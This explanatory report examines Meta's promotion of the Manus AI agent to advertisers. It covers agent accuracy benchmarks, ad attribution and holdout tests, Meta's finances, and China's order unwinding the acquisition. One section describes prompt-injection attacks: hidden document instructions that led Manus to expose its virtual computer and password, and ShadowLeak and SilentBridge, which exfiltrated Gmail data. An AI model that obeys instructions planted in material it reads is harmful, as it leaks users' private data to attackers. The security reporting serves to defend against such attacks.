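Later coverage made this evidence look larger than it was. PPC Land wrote that the thread included "multiple accounts" of wrong or unexpected output, but it quoted only Goldman's. Graphed cited both Goldman and PPC Land, and The Keyword then summarised Graphed in an article about "testing". All of this coverage relies on two named people who reported errors, and neither said how many questions he had asked, so an error rate can't be calculated. People are also more likely to post about errors, such as phantom phone calls, than about correct answers.

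Graphed's explanation was that Meta's API returns more than 700 metrics in a nested format and Manus had no agreed definitions for interpreting them, so it could confidently report a ROAS of 4.2 when the real one was 1.8. Both figures are hypothetical, and Graphed sells a competing product. Its proposed remedy included the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents find and use other services' tools and data. MCP can deliver data in a tidy form, but an agent can still misinterpret it. Graphed's point about definitions is stronger, and tests of other agents support it.

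### How similar agents scored

The closest test to the work Manus was doing comes from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AD-Bench*, began with 2,000 requests that real users had made on an advertising platform. Experts answered each one with standard tools while the researchers recorded their steps. By rerunning those steps, the researchers could produce a fresh correct answer whenever the data changed. They kept 225 requests for the final test and sorted them by difficulty:

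- 31 asked for a single figure, such as yesterday's total cost.
- 111 needed a filter or calculation, such as the weekly growth in cost.
- 83 needed a judgement based on several conditions, such as whether video and image ads both had excellent click rates.

Each model worked in a loop with nine tools, including account reports, a search engine for platform knowledge and a calculator that ran Python code. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered correctly on the first try. The first three models come from companies that also supplied Manus, and the last is a much smaller model included for comparison.

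| Model | All requests | Single figure | Calculation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.9 | 96.8 | 82.9 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 75.1 | 96.8 | 77.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 69.3 | 90.3 | 74.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 39.6 | 80.6 | 44.1 | 18.1 |

A report is less likely to be entirely correct than a score of 96.8% suggests, because it usually contains more than one figure. If each of ten simple figures had a 96.8% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten would be right only 72% of the time. In practice the errors would cluster, because one wrong date range spoils every figure that depends on it. More than 72% of reports would therefore be entirely correct, but some would be wrong throughout.

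Hu and colleagues found hallucination in only 3 of the 52 requests that Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong. It called the wrong tools or called them in the wrong order in 15 cases, and ignored part of the request in another 15. It also made 10 calculation errors and 8 errors in query details, such as the dates, the campaign filter or the attribution window. If Manus was similar, the phone calls it invented for Goldman were an unusual mistake. They were also easy to catch, because he knew there was no number in the ad. A report that covers the wrong week is harder to catch because it looks like a correct one.

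Hu and colleagues also used the benchmark to improve an agent already in use. The final version answered 70% of the benchmark correctly, while 88% of its ratings in a crowdsourced evaluation were thumbs-up. The raters may have seen easier requests, but the gap is still a reason not to treat user satisfaction as evidence of accurate answers.

These results apply only roughly to Manus. It used models from some of the same suppliers, in the same kind of loop. But Tencent's agent had a small set of tools built for this one job and needed three or four steps per request, while Manus was a general agent that had to work out how to use Meta's API. Manus also had a planning system, which may have helped on longer tasks. The scoring has a weakness too, because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the answers, including its own. Even so, the drop in scores from requests for single figures to requests for judgements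 is too large for these problems to explain, and it probably held for Manus as well.

Newer models still struggle when the data is more complicated. In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a year at a New York food delivery company, with 81 million orders and 235 database tables. They gave 14 models 210 jobs, such as measuring a promotion or banning fraudulent accounts, and could check the results against what had happened in the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, with a near-perfect score on 34.8% of the jobs, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did so on 13.8%. Earlier, in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 17 datasets, and the best one answered 57% of questions correctly on the first try.

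Most questions about an ad account are much easier than these. Tomitsuka and colleagues also warn that their test compares agents and does not predict how one would do at a real company. But the way the models failed carries over to ad accounts. Many used sound methods but measured the wrong thing or pursued the wrong goal. They were also overconfident. Ranges they gave that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so only 45% of the time. An advertiser who asks an agent to forecast next month's sales should expect a wider range than the agent gives.

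### Errors of arithmetic, definition and causation

If an agent averages the ROAS of the shoe shop's two campaigns, it will report 4.75, when the pooled figure is 4.0. Arithmetic errors like this are the easiest kind to find, because the inputs are on the page and anyone can redo the calculation. They are also the kind that better models avoid most readily. In the Tencent test, Claude Opus 4.7 made calculation errors on 10 of the 225 requests, and the small Qwen model made them on 48.

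Errors of definition are harder to see because every number can be correct. Jon Loomer Digital describes a common case in which Ads Manager credits an ad with 20 purchases, but the business finds only 15 sales of the product in the ad. The other five purchases are real, but those customers clicked the ad and bought something else, and Meta counts any purchase. If the ad cost $600, the cost per purchase was $30 and the cost per sale of the advertised product was $40. An agent asked for the second figure could give the first.

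Counting only sales of the advertised product is not always better. Loomer also describes a shop whose ad for an unpopular product was getting 80% of the budget. The owner wanted to turn it off, but the ad was bringing in people who bought other things, and it led to more purchases than the shop's other ads. An agent that counted only sales of the unpopular product would have recommended turning the ad off, and the shop might have lost its most productive ad.

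Even the strongest models get definitions wrong. One Argo-Bench task was to find out whether discount offers had paid off among members and non-members of the delivery company's subscription scheme. Members whose card payment failed lost their benefits after seven days, but their contracts stayed on record for weeks. Twenty-four of the failing attempts used the contract dates to decide who was a member, and seven of those got every other figure right to within a few dollars. The only three successful attempts worked out membership from the billing history and checked it against orders that had received a member benefit.

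A better model will catch more of these discrepancies if the data contains the clue and the model acts on it. In another Argo-Bench job, 46 of 47 completed attempts gave the wrong count of location reports, because the app sent a report every half hour but the database stored only one an hour. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap, wrote that its count did not establish the true number, and submitted the count anyway. An advertiser who copied only the number from such an answer into a slide would lose the warning.

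Nothing in an ad account can show whether an owner who asks about "sales" means all purchases or only boots, or whether she subtracts returns. She has to explain this to the agent, ideally in a short file of definitions that it reads before every report. The file needs updating when Meta changes a definition, as it did with clicks in March 2026. According to *Meta Ads for MI Connector*, the documentation for Salesforce's link to the same data, Meta now puts likes, shares and comments in a separate "engaged-through" category.

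It is even harder to tell which sales the ads caused. Suppose that 30% of the $10,000 in revenue credited to the shoe shop's ads would have come in anyway, from people who had already decided to buy. The ads then caused $7,000 of sales. Dividing that by the $2,500 spent on them gives a return of 2.8 instead of 4.0. Marketers call this incremental ROAS, because it counts only sales that would not have happened without the ads.

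The true share may be much lower than 30%. PPC Land has reported cases in which automated shopping campaigns generated only 17% of the sales Meta credited to them. At that rate, a ROAS of 4.0 would become 0.68, and the shop would lose money on its advertising even before counting the cost of the shoes.

No AI, however capable, could work out the 30% from the credited sales alone, because the shop's account would look the same whether the ads had caused all of those purchases or only half. More elaborate statistics do not necessarily help. *When Predictive Fit Misleads*, a 2026 paper on models that estimate the effect of advertising from past spending and sales, argues that predicting sales well is not enough to show that a model has the causes right. If a shop advertises most in December, when people buy boots anyway, its model could predict sales very well and still give the ads far too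 much credit.

### How a holdout test works

The usual way to measure incremental sales is a holdout test, in which the advertiser withholds ads from some people chosen at random. Suppose the shoe shop splits its 200,000 potential customers into two equal groups. It spends its $2,500 on ads for one group and shows none to the other. The first group buys 150 pairs of shoes at $100 each, and the second buys 80.

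People were assigned to the two groups at random, so the second group bought roughly what the first would have bought without the ads. The ads therefore added about 70 sales, worth $7,000, for an incremental ROAS of 2.8. Meta credits the ads with 100 sales, but about 30 of those buyers would have bought anyway. Another 50 people in the first group bought shoes without Meta crediting an ad.

The shop has to count everyone in the first group, including people who never saw an ad. Meta chooses to show ads to people who seem likely to buy, and they would probably have bought more shoes than the others even without the ads. Comparing only the people who saw an ad with everybody else therefore wouldn't show how many sales the ads caused.

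Small businesses also have few sales to compare, so chance can affect the result a great deal. With only 150 and 80 sales, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is about 30 sales either way, which means the incremental ROAS could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.0. The test shows that the ads increased sales, but it barely rules out Meta's figure. A longer test or a larger audience would narrow the range.

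Meta also offers a setting called incremental attribution, which estimates how many sales would not have happened without the ads. According to Seer Interactive's *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution setting on $1M in Ad Spend*, Meta makes this estimate by comparing the behavior of people who saw the ads with that of people who did not. The estimate is more useful than ordinary credited sales for deciding how much to spend, but it is still Meta's own estimate of how well its ads work, so an advertiser with a large budget has good reason to run a separate test.

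An agent can suggest a holdout test, calculate the sample size and analyse the results, but it needs a clear goal. In one group of Argo-Bench jobs, models had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from a yearly budget for courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra found places and times where the company had randomly withheld bonuses, a ready-made holdout test, and cut the bonuses that attracted the fewest hours of work. But the company paid bonuses to avoid even more expensive surge pay. The plan lost $86,281, while an equal cut everywhere would have saved $400,000.

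Claude Opus 5.5 worked out what the bonuses were for and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million. When the instructions explained the purpose of the bonuses and mentioned that a holdout existed, the average score across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100. For the shoe shop, the equivalent is telling the agent whether the goal is more revenue, more profit or more new customers, and giving it the results of any past experiments.

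Without such results, an agent may make up a causal explanation. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Raghavan, 2026) lists unsupported causal claims among the failures to look for in this kind of software. Some of the prompts that Manus suggested for its connector were likely to produce such claims. To name the three best ways to improve an account, for example, an agent has to predict the effects of changes, but the connector supplied only records of what had already happened.

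An advertiser also can't rely on an agent to judge other people's evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, which in one scenario was a return on ad spend. One source sometimes supported its estimate with impossible statistics. Across all the scenarios, these increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid statistics did.

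The flaw in the marketing example was especially hard to spot. The example cited a measure of statistical significance that the test described could not have produced, and the best model identified the problem only 23% of the time, even when reviewing the claim on its own. Telling models to check the statistics made some of them more suspicious, but they also trusted valid statistics less. If a consultant's slides present a ROAS of 6 as proven, someone who understands the test should check that claim before an agent uses the number in a budget plan.

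### What read-only access protected

Read-only access was a real safeguard, particularly if Meta's servers enforced it. With that limit in place, the most harm the connector could cause inside the ad account was to give the owner a bad recommendation that she then carried out herself.

But the permission did nothing to keep the data secret. An agent that can read an ad account has access to what a business spends, which ads work and who responds to them, all of which would be useful to a competitor. The limit also applied only to one connector. The same user might have given Manus permission to publish on Instagram or use a logged-in browser.

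An outsider could exploit this mainly through prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an agent reads so that the agent mistakes it for instructions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the underlying weakness is that language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. A model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text.

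The shoe shop's owner might connect her email as well as her ad account, then ask Manus to compare her results with a competitor's prices. The competitor's page, or an old message in her inbox, could contain instructions written for AI agents. If Manus followed them, it might send her campaign results to a stranger. Nothing in the ad account would change, and Meta's servers would have received only an ordinary, authorised request for data.

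*Manus Agent Security Risks*, a 2026 profile by the security company Adversa AI, describes the danger as the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent reads untrusted material, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world in the same session. The ads connector gave Manus access to private data, and a web browser could let it read untrusted material and communicate with the outside world.

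Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* demonstrates such an attack on Manus. The user asked only for a summary of a document, but the document contained hidden instructions. Manus followed them, opened its virtual computer to the internet and gave away the password. The researcher then had full control of that machine, including any files and access keys on it. The machine's isolation from other tasks would have limited the damage, but the files could have included an advertiser's campaign data.

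The researcher reported the problem to Manus on 1 June 2025 by ordinary support email because he could find no other channel. They corresponded, but when he published his account it was still unclear what Manus would fix. Adversa AI also describes a later set of attacks, called SilentBridge, which the security company Aurascape found. These attacks needed no click from the user and gave the attacker control of the virtual computer and access to data in Gmail. Each of the three versions had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

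Adversa AI mentions no fix for either set of flaws, but Manus ran on its own servers and could have fixed them without telling anyone. The profile's overall ratings deserve less weight than the attacks it cites, because Adversa AI has an interest in selling AI security and gives four parts of Manus a 5 on a scale with a maximum of 4. It also found no approval step for individual actions, whereas Manus says its cloud browser asks the user before doing anything major.

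Other companies' agents have had the same weakness. The Record reported on an attack called ShadowLeak, in which instructions in an email could make OpenAI's Deep Research agent send out private information from a user's Gmail account. OpenAI fixed it, but the researchers who found it warned that the method could work through any connector that feeds text to an agent, including those for Google Drive and Dropbox. Fixing one route, whether in OpenAI's agent or in Manus, does not remove the underlying problem.

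Some customers also worried about Meta's ownership of Manus. A business that connected its sales records or its Google advertising results was giving them to a subsidiary of a company that competes with Google to sell ads. According to Graphed, which cites CNBC, some business customers left soon after Meta bought Manus. Karl Yeh, co-founder of the consulting firm 0260.AI, stopped using Manus and advised his clients to do the same. Neither Graphed nor PPC Land reports that Meta misused any customer's data.

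An advertiser could avoid much of the risk by giving each task only the access it needed. For a weekly ROAS report, that meant the ads connector without email or web browsing. An advertiser who also wanted to study competitors' websites could do that in a separate task with no access to the ad account, then compare the two results manually. Adversa AI recommends read-only permissions by default and human approval for actions such as sending messages. With these precautions, advertisers lose some of the convenience they wanted from a general agent, which is most useful when it can combine everything it has access to.

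## Why did Meta promote Manus to advertisers?

Meta does not seem to have said publicly why it put Manus in Ads Manager, but two weeks before the link appeared, its executives told investors they wanted Manus to bring in more subscribers, improve results for advertisers, and provide technology for Meta's own agents. Commentators suggested that Meta also needed to show investors a return on its AI spending. If Manus had led businesses to spend even slightly more on ads, Meta would have gained far more than it could from subscriptions, but there is no public data on whether this happened.

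### What Meta was earning and spending

Almost all of Meta's revenue comes from ads. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Meta earned $58.1 billion from advertising, 24% more than a year earlier, out of total revenue of $59.9 billion. Its capital spending, which covers long-term assets such as data centres and servers, was $22.1 billion that quarter. It forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, compared with $72.2 billion in 2025.

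Meta has raised all or part of that forecast three times since. On its April earnings call, Meta attributed most of the first increase to higher component prices, particularly for memory, which means much of the extra spending added no computing power. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter, the latest Meta has reported, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The table also shows free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending.

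| Quarter | Ad revenue ($bn) | Growth on a year earlier | Capital spending ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) | Forecast capital spending for 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 58.1 | 24% | 22.1 | 14.1 | 115–135 |
| Q1 2026 | 55.0 | 33% | 19.8 | 12.4 | 125–145 |
| Q2 2026 | 59.4 | 27% | 31.1 | 0.8 | 130–145 |
| Q3 2026 | 63.1 | 26% | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

To meet its latest forecast, Meta would have to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the last three months of 2026, more than twice what it spent in the same months of 2025. Its long-term debt has also grown, from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $83.7 billion in June 2026.

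Meta's operating profit fell 37% in the third quarter, to $13.0 billion. The main cause was a settlement with US states over young people's safety, not AI. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that profit would have been $22.9 billion without the settlement.

Even so, investors had doubts about the AI spending. Gerut quotes an S&P Global analyst who wrote that they still wanted to know how it would produce returns. In April, JPMorgan's Doug Anmuth downgraded Meta's shares and wrote that it had "a more challenging path to returns on heavy AI capex beyond advertising", according to the Miami Herald's *Meta borrows an ad tactic it usually bans on its own apps*. The article also argues that any product Meta had paid $2 billion for needed to show returns fast. That seems unlikely to have been the main pressure, because Meta's capital spending in the fourth quarter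 came to about $2 billion every eight days.

### Why AI pays most easily in advertising

In Meta's ad auction, better predictions of who will buy already make ad space more valuable. If a shop bids $10 per sale, showing its ad to someone with a 3 in 1,000 chance of buying is worth 3 cents to the shop. If a better AI model finds someone with a 4 in 1,000 chance, the space is worth 4 cents. It also becomes more valuable to rival advertisers, so Meta can earn more from it without new customers or products.

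As an example, Susan Li said on the January call that a new model had raised conversion rates on Instagram by 3%, meaning that more of the people who saw an ad did what the advertiser wanted. The average price of an ad rose 6% that quarter, largely because ads performed better, she said. These are Meta's own measurements, and the gains are small, but they apply to a business that took in $196.2 billion in 2025.

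Meta's apps earned only $801 million from sources other than ads in the fourth quarter. On the same call, Zuckerberg said that ads would be "by far, the most important driver of growth" for the next couple of years, and that even a very fast-growing new product would take time to matter beside them. By October 2026, Meta's management said that its new AI businesses could begin to add revenue in 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings*.

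However, the success of the models that choose ads was only weak evidence that Manus would be profitable. Those models work in every auction, even for advertisers who have never heard of them, while Manus could help only advertisers who opened it, asked a sensible question and acted on the answer.

### How Manus could have made money for Meta

Subscriptions were the most direct way for Meta to make money from Manus. On a follow-up call after the January results, Chad Heaton, Meta's vice president of finance, said Manus was part of a plan to charge for high-value AI features. He repeated that Meta aimed to sell the subscription to many more businesses. A link in Ads Manager was a cheap way to start because it reached Meta's existing advertisers.

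But the $125 million yearly revenue rate that Manus announced in December was only about 0.06% of Meta's revenue for 2025, and Manus had to pay its model suppliers out of that. A 1% rise in Meta's ad revenue would be worth nearly $2 billion a year. Manus would have needed about 8.6 million subscribers on its $19 plan to bring in as much. For comparison, Li said in April that just over 8 million advertisers were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads.

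Meta's pop-ups promised to save advertisers time, but that alone earns Meta nothing. Suppose Manus cuts the shoe shop owner's weekly reporting from three hours to one, including the time she spends checking the figures, and she uses the other two hours to pack orders. Meta gains only if she also pays for Manus, makes more ads, or keeps advertising when she would otherwise have given up. Meta's executives did not explain on the January calls how saved time would turn into revenue.

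Meta would have gained the most from higher ad spending, since a 1% rise would have brought in about 16 times Manus's entire revenue. Zuckerberg came close to this argument when he said that building Manus into Meta's business tools would speed up the results businesses got from Meta's existing products and add "new lines". He did not say that businesses would spend more, or explain whether the new lines were products or sources of revenue.

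The link between better results and bigger budgets is therefore an inference, though a natural one. Social Media Today argued in February that Meta had little to show for its AI spending, that AI helped it most directly in advertising, and that this was "likely why" it was keen to get Manus into Ads Manager. It also said Manus could help Meta demonstrate the value of its AI immediately. The Keyword suggested that Manus could move Meta closer to automating the whole ad process. Neither publication cited anyone at Meta for these motives.

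Meta said it wanted Manus as a base for other agents. Li told analysts on the follow-up call that Meta would use Manus's technology in the agents it was building for businesses, which answer customers' questions in apps such as WhatsApp. People were having about 1 million conversations a week with those agents in January and more than 10 million by April, but most businesses were not yet paying for them. MediaPost also linked Manus to Meta's plans for AI shopping tools, though Zuckerberg didn't mention Manus when he discussed those tools on the January call.

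Meta's plan for other agents explains why it bought Manus better than why it promoted Manus to advertisers. Meta could have used Manus's software and engineers without showing advertisers pop-ups. It might have learned what businesses ask an agent to do by having more advertisers on Manus, but its executives did not give that as a reason.

### Did it work?

Meta does not appear to have published how many advertisers used Manus or how much revenue it added. In her prepared remarks on 29 April, Li gave figures for several other AI tools but did not mention Manus. The omission may be weak evidence of how many people were using it, because China had ordered the purchase undone two days earlier.

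Meta's accounts provide only weak evidence of its motive. Manus subscriptions would most likely have counted as "other revenue", which rose from $801 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $885 million in the first quarter of 2026. At its December rate, Manus would have contributed about $31 million a quarter. Li attributed the growth in other revenue over the past year mainly to paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions, but did not say which subscriptions.

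Ad revenue is an even worse guide, because Manus probably had almost nothing to do with growth rising from 24% to 33% in the quarter when it appeared in Ads Manager. Exchange rates accounted for four percentage points. Meta also showed 19% more ads, which Li attributed mainly to more users and higher engagement. A reporting tool for advertisers could hardly have caused either.

Manus could in principle have contributed to the 12% rise in the average price of an ad by making advertisers willing to pay more, but the ads connector officially launched on 18 March, with less than two weeks of the quarter left. Growth then slowed to 27% and 26% in the next two quarters. Neither the earlier jump nor this slowdown is a reason to think that Manus affected Meta's sales.

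Only some advertisers saw the pop-ups. If Meta chose them at random, as in a holdout test, it could measure the pop-ups' effect on ad spending by comparing what the two groups later spent. Meta does not seem to have published such a comparison.

### Selling ads and advice on buying them

Meta earns more when a business spends more on ads, whether or not the business profits. An adviser that Meta owns may therefore favour a bigger budget when a smaller one would be better for the advertiser.

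Suppose the shoe shop keeps $40 of every $100 in sales after paying for the shoes, and doubles its advertising budget from $2,500 to $5,000. For simplicity, assume that the ads caused all the sales Meta credits to them.

| Invented figures | $2,500 budget | $5,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sales from ads | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| ROAS | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Left after paying for the shoes | $4,000 | $6,000 |
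| Shop's profit after paying for ads | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Meta's revenue | $2,500 | $5,000 |

An agent could recommend the larger budget using only correct numbers. It could point out that sales are up by half and that a ROAS of 3.0 is still above the shop's break-even point of 2.5. But the second $2,500 brought in only $2,000 after the cost of the shoes, so the shop lost $500 on it while Meta's revenue from the shop doubled. An agent can also mislead by leaving out alternatives, such as advertising on Google instead.

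No public evidence suggests that Meta adjusted Manus to encourage spending. Testers who complained about Manus in February and March said it invented figures, not that it pressured them to spend, and Manus's language models came from other companies. The ads connector also left every decision to the advertiser. In The Keyword, Alexander Zakharov advised brands to set budget caps and audience exclusions in advance, advice that better suits software that can change a campaign.

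Meta also has a good reason to want advertisers to make money. A business that keeps losing money on ads will eventually stop buying them, and each bidder who leaves the auction makes ad space a little cheaper for the rest. Meta's results partly support this view. Heaton said that conversions, adjusted for their value to advertisers, were growing faster than the number of ads shown. Li said that the latest version of Meta's incremental attribution feature, which is meant to identify sales that ads caused, produced 24% more incremental sales and other results than its standard model. Meta would have had little reason to build this feature if it cared only about looking good in its own reports.

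Meta made these measurements itself, though, and when an analyst asked how much advertisers were paying per result, Heaton called the trend "healthy" without giving a number. The argument also has a gap, because the shoe shop still makes $1,000 with the larger budget, so its owner would probably keep advertising. Meta's interest in keeping her as a customer protects her from ruinous advice, but not from spending somewhat too much. Small shops often can't tell which sales their ads caused, which weakens that protection further.

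To test which effect is stronger, a platform could offer its agent to a random half of a large group of advertisers, then compare the two halves' spending and profits after a year, using profit figures from the businesses' own books. If the advertisers with the agent spent more and made more profit, that would support Meta's side. If their spending rose but their profit stayed the same or fell, the agent would be benefiting the platform at their expense.

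Outsiders could run a cheaper test by giving Manus a set of invented accounts in which the right answer is to cut the budget, and counting how often it recommends a cut. They could then compare its results with those of an agent from a company that sells no ads. Nobody seems to have published results from either test for Manus.

### The "side hustle" videos

In spring 2026, Manus also advertised to people who had no business. Shopifreaks' *Meta-owned Manus runs get-rich-quick ads* (2026) summarised The Verge's report on the campaign on 1 May. According to The Verge's article, which techyes reproduces, the ads told viewers to find local businesses with bad websites or none, use AI to build new sites, then phone the owners and sell them the sites. One video, from an account called "Manus AI by Meta", described this as an "Easy side hustle" that "absolutely anybody can do". It claimed that the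 work took less than 10 minutes and could bring in a "potential $5k a month".

Someone might be able to build a simple site in ten minutes, but selling it would take longer. To make $5,000 a month at, say, $500 a site, they would have to find ten business owners every month and persuade them to buy.

Manus also paid creators to run accounts on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube that promoted the same scheme in very similar videos. AI Directory points out that all three platforms require labels on paid promotions, but many of the posts did not clearly disclose the payment. The creators' TikTok accounts came down after The Verge asked about them, and AI Directory reports that TikTok seemed to have banned some.

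Manus spokesperson Ronghui Li told The Verge that the company worked with outside agencies on paid creator programmes and that the creators were responsible for disclosure. Advertising lawyers told The Verge that leaving this to the creators probably broke disclosure laws in several jurisdictions. Manus also said that it did not endorse exaggerated earnings claims and was reviewing the videos.

None of this coverage shows that Meta approved the campaign. But Meta had spent years demoting posts that make empty promises of easy money, as the Miami Herald article points out, and it now owned a company that was paying people to publish such posts on Instagram.

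## What happened when China ordered the acquisition undone?

China's Ministry of Commerce announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026, and on 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning body, ordered the companies to undo it. Meta cut Manus off from its internal systems in June, and Manus became independent again on 1 September. Advertisers could still connect Manus to Ads Manager after the June cut, but in August Manus deleted months of some users' work. Nobody seems to have established publicly whether the Tools entry or the connector still exists.

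### From review to order

On 8 January, ten days after Meta announced the purchase, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said that companies investing abroad, exporting technology or moving data across borders had to follow Chinese law, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026). The spokesperson said the ministry would work with other departments to check whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were already considering whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore.

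Meta still promoted Manus to advertisers during the review, and both the Tools entry and the Ads Manager connector appeared in that period. Neither company is known to have warned advertisers that the agent might soon change owners again.

In March, Chinese officials called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two men had since been unable to leave the country. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis that draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes this as guidance to stay rather than a formal exit ban. The Commerce Ministry said on 2 April that it was not aware of the matter. About 100 Manus employees had moved to Meta's Singapore offices, where work continued without the two founders.

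The NDRC published its one-sentence order on 27 April. In the English version in Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026), the office that reviews foreign investment "has decided to block the foreign acquisition of the Manus project" and requires the parties to unwind the deal. The NDRC did not name Meta, give a reason or set a public deadline.

Some reports attribute more to the NDRC than it published. The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026) and PPC Land (2026) reported that the NDRC had found violations of foreign investment and technology export rules. In January, the Commerce Ministry had promised to consider export rules, among other rules, but as Chambers points out, no Chinese authority has publicly found that Manus broke them.

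MediaPost's *China Blocks Meta's Manus Acquisition After Ads Manager Integration* reports that a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" and that Meta expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". Meta had given much the same answer in March. It did not say which country's law it meant, and a purchase can be lawful in the United States and Singapore but prohibited by China. Meta also had no obvious way to test its claim, because Chinese law allows neither an administrative appeal nor a lawsuit against a security review decision.

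### Why moving to Singapore did not settle the matter

Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. China most likely claimed jurisdiction over the deal under its Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in 2021. The NDRC did not cite the measures in its statement, but O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's briefing, infers their use from the office that issued the order.

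The Chinese text of the Measures, *外商投资安全审查办法*, covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". Foreign investors must notify the office before they take control of a business in certain fields, including important internet services and key technologies. Control can mean owning more than half the shares or having a strong influence over the company's management, staff, finances or technology. If the office prohibits an investment already made, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation.

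Chambers suggests that buying a Singaporean company could count as an investment in China because of the product's history. Engineers at the original Beijing company developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao still owned 28% of that company in early 2025. The product and its core team then moved abroad, where Meta bought them. On this reading, Meta had indirectly acquired something Chinese, even though the seller was Singaporean. Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, calls this principle "substance over form" in *The Meta-Manus deal* and thinks officials saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese regulation.

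The law firm O'Melveny suggests that by referring to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, the NDRC signalled that it was looking past the corporate structure. The wording is weak evidence for this. The Chinese phrase, which 吕 gives as 外资收购Manus项目, can also mean "the project of a foreign buyer acquiring Manus", so "project" may only be an official's label for the deal. Xinhua, the state news agency, read it that way in *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), which refers to "the Manus acquisition project".

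One objection is that a founder cannot know from this how many ties to China a company must cut, since even Manus's withdrawal from China in 2025 was not enough. Chambers accepts that the boundary is blurred, but compares the case with the August 2020 US order requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. That order also came long after the purchase it concerned, ByteDance's 2017 takeover of the app Musical.ly. The US government had a clearer local connection, though, because Musical.ly had a business and users in the United States.

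China could have used other laws, but they were less suited to undoing a purchase. According to O'Melveny, export controls and data rules gave officials no power to reverse a change of ownership. A competition review could have reversed it, but would have taken longer and required published reasons. The firm describes the Manus order as the first under the 2021 Measures to undo a purchase that had already closed.

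### What Meta cut off in June

When China ordered the acquisition undone, investors including Tencent had already received their money, Manus's staff were working in Meta's offices, and Meta's employees were using Manus for internal projects. Meta began the separation at the start of June by barring Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data and stopping its own employees from using Manus for internal work.

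Bloomberg reported the split on 11 June after seeing an internal memo, and The Next Web and PPC Land both credit that report. According to some later accounts, Meta announced the split on 15 June, but these also appear to rely on Bloomberg's article, and no public announcement by Meta is known. PPC Land wrote that Meta had put up the barrier "today", although in the same article it dated the change to the start of the month.

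In the memo, Meta told employees that it was "sunsetting" Manus and that they should not start new projects with it and should move existing ones to Meta's own systems. These instructions were for Meta's staff, and Manus continued to serve its customers, although an advertiser who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded that Meta was closing the product. On 11 June, Manus still offered customers connections to Ads Manager, Instagram, Gmail and GitHub.

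Advertisers could keep using the connection because it depended on their permission, not on what Manus's employees were allowed to see inside Meta. Jon Loomer Digital's February test showed that the advertiser gave this permission. For this kind of connection, Meta normally gives the outside software an access token, a code that unlocks particular data. The software sends the token with every request, and Meta's servers check what it permits before they reply.

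Suppose the shoe shop's owner had connected her account in April. In June, a Manus engineer in Singapore could no longer open Meta's internal databases. But when the owner asked for last week's cost per click, Manus could still use her token to get the figures from the Marketing API, as any other company's reporting software could.

The Next Web thought the surviving connections raised questions about how complete the separation was. They are poor evidence of that, because Manus also connects to Gmail and GitHub, and their owners, Google and Microsoft, had never owned Manus. Meta has since made it easier for software companies it does not own to connect to its ad system, by opening its ads server in July to any developer with a registered Meta app (Levitan and Patel, 2026, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*).

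PPC Land had better reason to wonder how long advertisers' workflows would last. Even without a further order from China, the reports would have ended if Meta had withdrawn Manus's access to the API, Manus had removed the connector, or an advertiser had cancelled the permission. Neither Meta nor Manus is known to have taken these steps in June.

### Whose work Manus deleted in August

Two months later, the separation affected some customers much more directly. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), published on 11 August, announced that the company would delete data on 23 and 24 August that "certain users" had generated since 29 December 2025, the day Meta acquired Manus. The company attributed the deletion to the separation from Meta and to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", and said there had been no security breach.

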